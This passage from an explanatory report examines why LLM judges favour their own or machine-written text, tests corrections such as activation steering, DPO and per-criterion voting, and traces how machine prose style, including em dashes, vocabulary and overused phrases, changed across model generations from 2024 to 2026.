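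The study does not establish why the models' outputs overlap. Companies may use overlapping web data, similar training methods or text from one another's models. Whatever the cause, adding a fourth model that also calls time a river adds little variety to mixed training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

Models that write similarly may still judge differently. The same study also compared scores from language models, reward models and prompted judges with ratings from 25 people per answer. The scores tracked people's average ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good, and also when people disagreed among themselves. Some of the first drop is a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when the answers differ less in quality. The value of a panel depends on whether its judges err in the same direction,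 which these correlations do not show.

### Corrections aimed at own-model preference

Developers could try to correct each judge instead of relying on a panel. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it reads. They compared these numbers when a judge had wrongly chosen its own summary and when it had chosen fairly. They then added the average difference, called a steering vector, to the judge's internal numbers during later decisions.

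Llama 3.1 8B judged its own summaries of news articles against GPT-3.5's. To decide which choices were justified, the researchers used the majority vote of three other models, Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also checked 283 of these votes by hand.

Three of the four steering vectors reversed 97 per cent of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary, but they also reversed many justified ones. The table shows results for the two methods of building a vector when the judge did not know which summary was its own, and for DPO training as an alternative.

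| Method | Unjustified own choices reversed | Justified own choices reversed | Correct choices of the other summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector seems mainly to have pushed the judge towards the other model's summary, regardless of which was better. DPO corrected fewer biased choices but did much less damage. Warning the judge about its bias in the prompt corrected none of the biased choices.

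Li and colleagues tested ways to correct GPT-4's bias toward answers from models trained on GPT text, such as Vicuna. Each test pair included one such answer, and people had marked the better of the two. The researchers measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3. Asking it to reason first cut the difference to 15.6, while another automatic score adjustment raised it to 20.7.

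Having judges compare answers on one criterion at a time can also reduce their bias. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. The judges' preference for their own answers fell by 31.5 per cent on average and by 69.9 per cent for LongCat.

All these methods try to make a judge treat two machine texts fairly. Even if they succeeded, they would leave a shared preference for machine text in place. In the invented panel above, a perfect correction would remove the 0.6 points that each judge gives its own family but keep the full point that it gives every machine text. The steering experiment could even reinforce the shared preference, because it used the judgments of three models as its standard of fairness. If all three favoured a feature of machine style, making another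 judge favour it too would look like correcting a bias.

### What kind of diversity would help

A panel of judges can remove a preference only if some of its members don't have it. Those members could be trained on human choices, like the reward models that Fein and colleagues built from readers' votes, or use rubrics fitted to expert writing. They will keep people's biases, including a liking for lists, but they won't necessarily share the preferences that only models have.

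Adding one judge that doesn't favor machine text would change little if most of the others do. If three judges add 1 point to machine text and a fourth adds nothing, the average bonus falls only to 0.75. To reduce it further, developers would have to give the fourth judge more weight, or use human judgments to measure the shared bias and subtract it. They would have to make the subtraction for particular features, such as sentence length or formatting, because all the candidates in most preference data are machine-written, and taking a point off each one leaves their ranking unchanged.

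Models with different training data could also help, provided that their post-training data differs too. If a new company's base model is trained mostly on human text but then post-trained on GPT-4o's answers, its prose will have GPT-4o's habits, and it may share some of GPT-4o's preferences when used as a judge. Company names are therefore a poor guide to diversity. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, yet neither favoured its own student over the other's.

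Developers could test a proposed panel of judges on pairs of texts that readers have already judged, including pairs with human writing. Suppose two judges each disagree with readers on 30 per cent of the pairs. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9 per cent of pairs. If both are wrong on close to 30 per cent, the second judge adds almost nothing, even if it comes from a different model family.

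## How machine prose changed between 2024 and 2026

In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) compared models from about two years apart and found that the style had changed. If training on AI-generated text and AI feedback fixed one style, each new generation of models would keep writing in it.

The study began with essays on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation that other researchers had collected in 2024 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. In 2026 it used the same prompts with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 14B and Mistral Nemo 12B, collecting up to 1,000 essays per topic from each model. It also reran the old Mistral 7B twice. The new Mistral 7B essays closely resembled the old ones, so the collection method probably does not explain the difference between the cohorts.

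A principal component analysis of the essays on health misinformation looked for the weighted combinations of 150 common word frequencies along which the texts differed most. The first combination accounted for 37.6 per cent of the variation and largely separated the older models' texts from the newer models', although the analysis did not use dates. All six older models scored between 5.28 and 10.79, and five of the six newer ones scored between −11.34 and −2.14. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, both from OpenAI, were at opposite ends of the range.

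Words typical of the 2024 essays included "individuals", "information", "significant" and "promoting". Those typical of the 2026 essays included "because", "truth", "real", "not" and "but". Rudnicka and Juzek describe this as a move from formal, noun-heavy prose to more direct, argumentative prose.

The exception was Mistral Nemo, which scored 4.59, close to the older models. That score is consistent with its mid-2024 release, but also with its family, because the other Mistral model is in the 2024 cohort. Only GPT, Claude and Mistral appear in both cohorts, so the finding that cohort predicts style better than family is based on three families and one topic. The newer models are also small or low-cost, and the companies' largest models may have changed differently.

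Models from the same period can still differ widely in how often they use contractions. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236. Llama 3.1 70B, from the older cohort, used 5,502, a higher rate than four of the six newer models. The clearest change was in negative contractions such as "don't", which averaged 97 per million words in the 2024 cohort and 3,139 in the 2026 cohort. Without Haiku 4.5, the 2026 average was 857, almost nine times the 2024 average.

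Models from different companies had shifted in style in similar ways before. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and asked them to continue in the same style. Most models departed from the original style in the same direction, towards denser information and more explicit references. Rudnicka and Juzek suggest that companies may buy training data from the same suppliers, so a change in the data affects several model families at once. They did not test this, and training on one another's output could have the same effect.

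### Counts of individual habits

Rudnicka and Juzek had no human essays written to the same prompts, so they could not measure whether the newer prose was closer to human writing. Hindustan Times' *How to spot AI writing* reprints a July 2026 study by The Economist that used matched texts. The magazine had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its articles from short summaries, and compared 55,940 sentences by people and models. It also compared the machine versions with American journalism and popular novels.

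The models no longer overused "delve", and "tapestry" had become less common. They now overused "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", along with nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion". Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers. ChatGPT and Claude used constructions such as "not X but Y" most often. Some of this vocabulary may have come from the summaries, which were AI-generated.

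The Economist still found noun-heavy prose in 2026, while Rudnicka and Juzek found a move away from it. Both can be right, because The Economist compared models with journalists, and Rudnicka and Juzek compared new models with old ones. New models could write much less noun-heavy prose than old ones and still use more nouns than journalists do.

How much models seem to overuse em dashes depends on the human text they are compared with. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) had 18 recent models write emails, essays, social-media posts and workplace messages. Each model averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words. The human collections, which were office emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages from before ChatGPT, had at most 0.041. A model that uses far more em dashes than an office worker could still use fewer than a journalist.

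The largest count of such habits comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that sells search-optimisation services and benefits from attention to its research. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. Graphite later added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. All the models received the same prompt, which did not ask them to imitate people or avoid known habits (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*).

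Graphite counts a word, phrase or sentence pattern as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers do. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* gives the detailed figures for articles. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports figures for chat from a separate count by the evaluation website Arena.ai.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words, articles | 2.92 | 0.015 |
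| Em dashes per 1,000 words, chat | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words, chat | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence, chat | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer, chat | 453 | 481 |
| Overused patterns, articles | 2,666 | 2,548 |
| Divergence from human word use, articles | 0.064 | 0.052 |

Arena.ai's count supports Graphite's finding that em dashes nearly disappeared. Arena.ai used ordinary chat answers from August and September, so the two models may not have answered the same requests, but that is unlikely to explain a 95 per cent fall. The total number of overused patterns has no such independent check, although Graphite has published its data. Clubic notes that the technology site Gizmodo urged caution because Graphite is a marketing agency.

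That total fell by only 4 per cent between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but it has fallen by 32 per cent since Opus 4, which had 3,746 such patterns. The count also doesn't measure how overused each phrase is, so it stays the same if a phrase drops from 100 times the human rate to three times, or the reverse.

Divergence from human word use takes account of how common each word is. Let P(w) be the share of a model's words that are w, Q(w) the share among human writers, and M(w) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Graphite used, is

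½ · Σ P(w) · log[P(w) / M(w)] + ½ · Σ Q(w) · log[Q(w) / M(w)]

Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when two collections of text have identical word frequencies and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they share no words. A word that people use once per 1,000 words and a model uses twice adds about 0.00012. If the rates are once and twice per million words, it adds a thousandth as much. A model can therefore come closer to human writing in its common words, as Opus 5.5 did, while still overusing about as many phrases.

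OpenAI's models, by contrast, moved away from human writing. GPT-6 Astra's divergence was 0.109, up from 0.101 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Druck found that Astra was also further from human writing than GPT-4.1. The Economist's conclusion that machine prose becomes more human with every update therefore does not hold for every company.

Machine prose has also moved further from human prose in its vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared 240 people's answers to an exam question with answers from four ChatGPT models, each of which answered it 30 times. One measure was the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, and GPT-4.5 and o4-mini exceeded the human essays by more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The newer models were less human-like on this measure because their vocabulary was more varied, which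 many teachers would consider an improvement.

The study covers models only up to GPT-4.5 and a single essay question, but later work agrees with its main finding. Roongta and colleagues found that all 18 models they tested used a more varied vocabulary than people in all four kinds of writing. Inc. Russia, citing Graphite's data, reports that Opus 5.5's more varied vocabulary, longer words, formulaic endings and greater length are among the strongest remaining differences from human writers.

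### What developers corrected on purpose

Some of these changes were deliberate. Anthropic says it worked on Opus 5.5's writing quality and clarity, according to menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”*. The company wanted the model to get to the point sooner, use fewer heavy phrasings and follow users' style instructions more closely. The article also reports Arena.ai's finding that words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common as the dashes disappeared. Anthropic has not explained which change in training removed the dashes.

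OpenAI's documented corrections rely more on instructions. Lamba recalls in *The Optionality Trap* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would finally obey users who told it to avoid em dashes, which Altman called a "small-but-happy win". This does not change how the model writes for users who don't give that instruction.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, says that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions and tends to use lists and tables. Its sample prompt tells the model to avoid "delve", "leverage" and "genuinely", and to avoid contrasts such as "X, not Y" when the user has not raised the alternative. The advice on contrasts is consistent with Druck's finding that Astra uses corrective phrases, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as people do. Like OpenAI's earlier instruction against goblins, the prompt may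 only hide the habit.

OpenAI's guide to the next version, *Using GPT-6.2*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct by default, and no longer lists words to avoid. OpenAI does not say whether the model has stopped using those words. The guide warns instead that during long tasks the model can carry shorthand from its own reasoning, or from other AI agents, into its final answer. One model's shorthand can therefore reach another model's prose without any training.

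Correcting a habit may also just change its form. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, lalitm searched a programmer's saved conversations and found that Opus 5 had switched from em dashes to double hyphens in code comments. This probably doesn't explain the later fall in em dashes in Opus 5.5's articles, because Druck counts double hyphens as em dashes.

### Erosion, replacement or concealment

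The decline of "delve" and the em dash has three possible explanations. Machine prose may be gradually becoming more like human prose. New habits may be replacing old ones at about the same rate. Or developers may be removing only the habits that readers have learned to recognise, while less noticeable ones remain. All three would lead to a decline in well-known habits, so telling them apart requires evidence about less familiar ones.

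| Reading | Less noticeable old habits | New habits | Distance from human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Decline | Few | Shrinks |
| Replacement | Decline | Many | Stays about the same |
| Removal of visible signs | Persist | Few | Shrinks slightly |

Claude provides the best evidence that machine style has eroded. Its word use moved closer to that of human writers between Opus 4 and Opus 5 and again with Opus 5.5, and it overused fewer patterns each time. Opus 5.5 largely dropped Opus 5's overuse of "is genuinely" but acquired other habits, such as writing "this matters" 116 times as often as people do.

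Replacement of old patterns by new ones fits the GPT models better. Druck found about 3,700 overused patterns in Astra's writing, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Of all the patterns in either model, 45 per cent appeared in both. If the two models had equal numbers of patterns, about 62 per cent of Astra's would already have been in Sol's writing and 38 per cent would be new. Some of the apparent turnover is presumably due to chance, since a phrase near the threshold can appear at 1.9 times the human rate in one model and 2.1 times in the next.

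The unusually varied vocabulary supports the third reading, because it appears in models from both early 2025 and late 2026, and few readers would notice it. Druck also found that the average strength of 11 well-known habits fell by 21 to 50 per cent, depending on the model family, although thousands of other patterns remained. But developers have not removed every visible sign. Astra still overuses phrasing like "not X but Y", which is among the most mocked habits of machine prose.

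Machine text also remains easy for software to recognise. When Roongta and colleagues tried to rank their models with the commercial detector Pangram, it gave every machine text in the sample the same score. But a company can retrain its detector on each new model, so this result does not show that the features of older machine text survived. A detector trained only on text from 2024 would be a better test. If it still recognised machine prose from 2026, some features must have lasted.

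Correcting a model's overuse of one feature can also leave it as far from human writing as before, because it may then use that feature too little. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5.5 uses em dashes at less than 1 per cent of the human rate, so an em dash there now suggests a human writer.

### Whether the preference changes with the style

Judges could keep preferring machine prose to human writing even as machine style changes, because they may come to favour whatever style is current when developers train them. This could happen if, as Wataoka and colleagues proposed, judges favour text that is predictable to them. A judge trained on the prose of 2026 would then favour the prose of 2026.

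Researchers could test this by asking judges from 2024 and 2026 to choose between paired texts, one written by a human and the other by a model from either year. They would use only pairs whose two texts readers had already rated as equally good. The table uses invented figures to show how often each judge would choose the machine text under four assumptions.

| What judges favour | 2024 judge, 2024 text | 2024 judge, 2026 text | 2026 judge, 2024 text | 2026 judge, 2026 text |
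|---|---|---|---|---|
| The style of their own period | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| The 2024 style only | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Something all machine text shares | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Machine text at first, nothing later | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

A single number separates the first case from the others. Take the new judge's rate for new text minus its rate for old text, and subtract the same difference for the old judge:

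D = (new judge, new text − new judge, old text) − (old judge, new text − old judge, old text)

D is 20 percentage points in the first row and zero in the rest. If the 2026 texts are simply better and both judges detect this equally well, the improvement does not affect D. If newer judges are better at detecting quality, D could rise without any preference for a style, so human readers need to match the pairs for quality. The judges should also come from different model families than the writers, so that own-model preference does not add to D.

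The percentages from the studies of product descriptions and academic papers cannot fill in the table, because those studies used judges and text from the same period and did not match the texts for quality. In the closest test of a new judge on old text, two newer reward models scored machine prose from 2023 and earlier about level with human prose. That result fits both the first and last rows of the table. Running the same reward models on text from 2026 would distinguish between the two rows.

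The wording of the question would matter too. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score articles, with authorship hidden, for "mannered" prose, meaning metaphor and flourish where a plain statement would do. On a scale from 0 to 100, human articles averaged 6.65, Opus 5.5's 10.57 and Opus 5's 16.75. A model can overuse a feature and still penalise it when the instructions name it as a fault. If asked only which article was better, Opus 5 might still have chosen its own.

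Much of the material for the test already exists. Rudnicka and Juzek have essays from both cohorts on identical prompts, and several of the 2024 models are open, so researchers can still run them as judges. The test still needs human essays on the same four topics and readers' ratings of all three kinds of essay.
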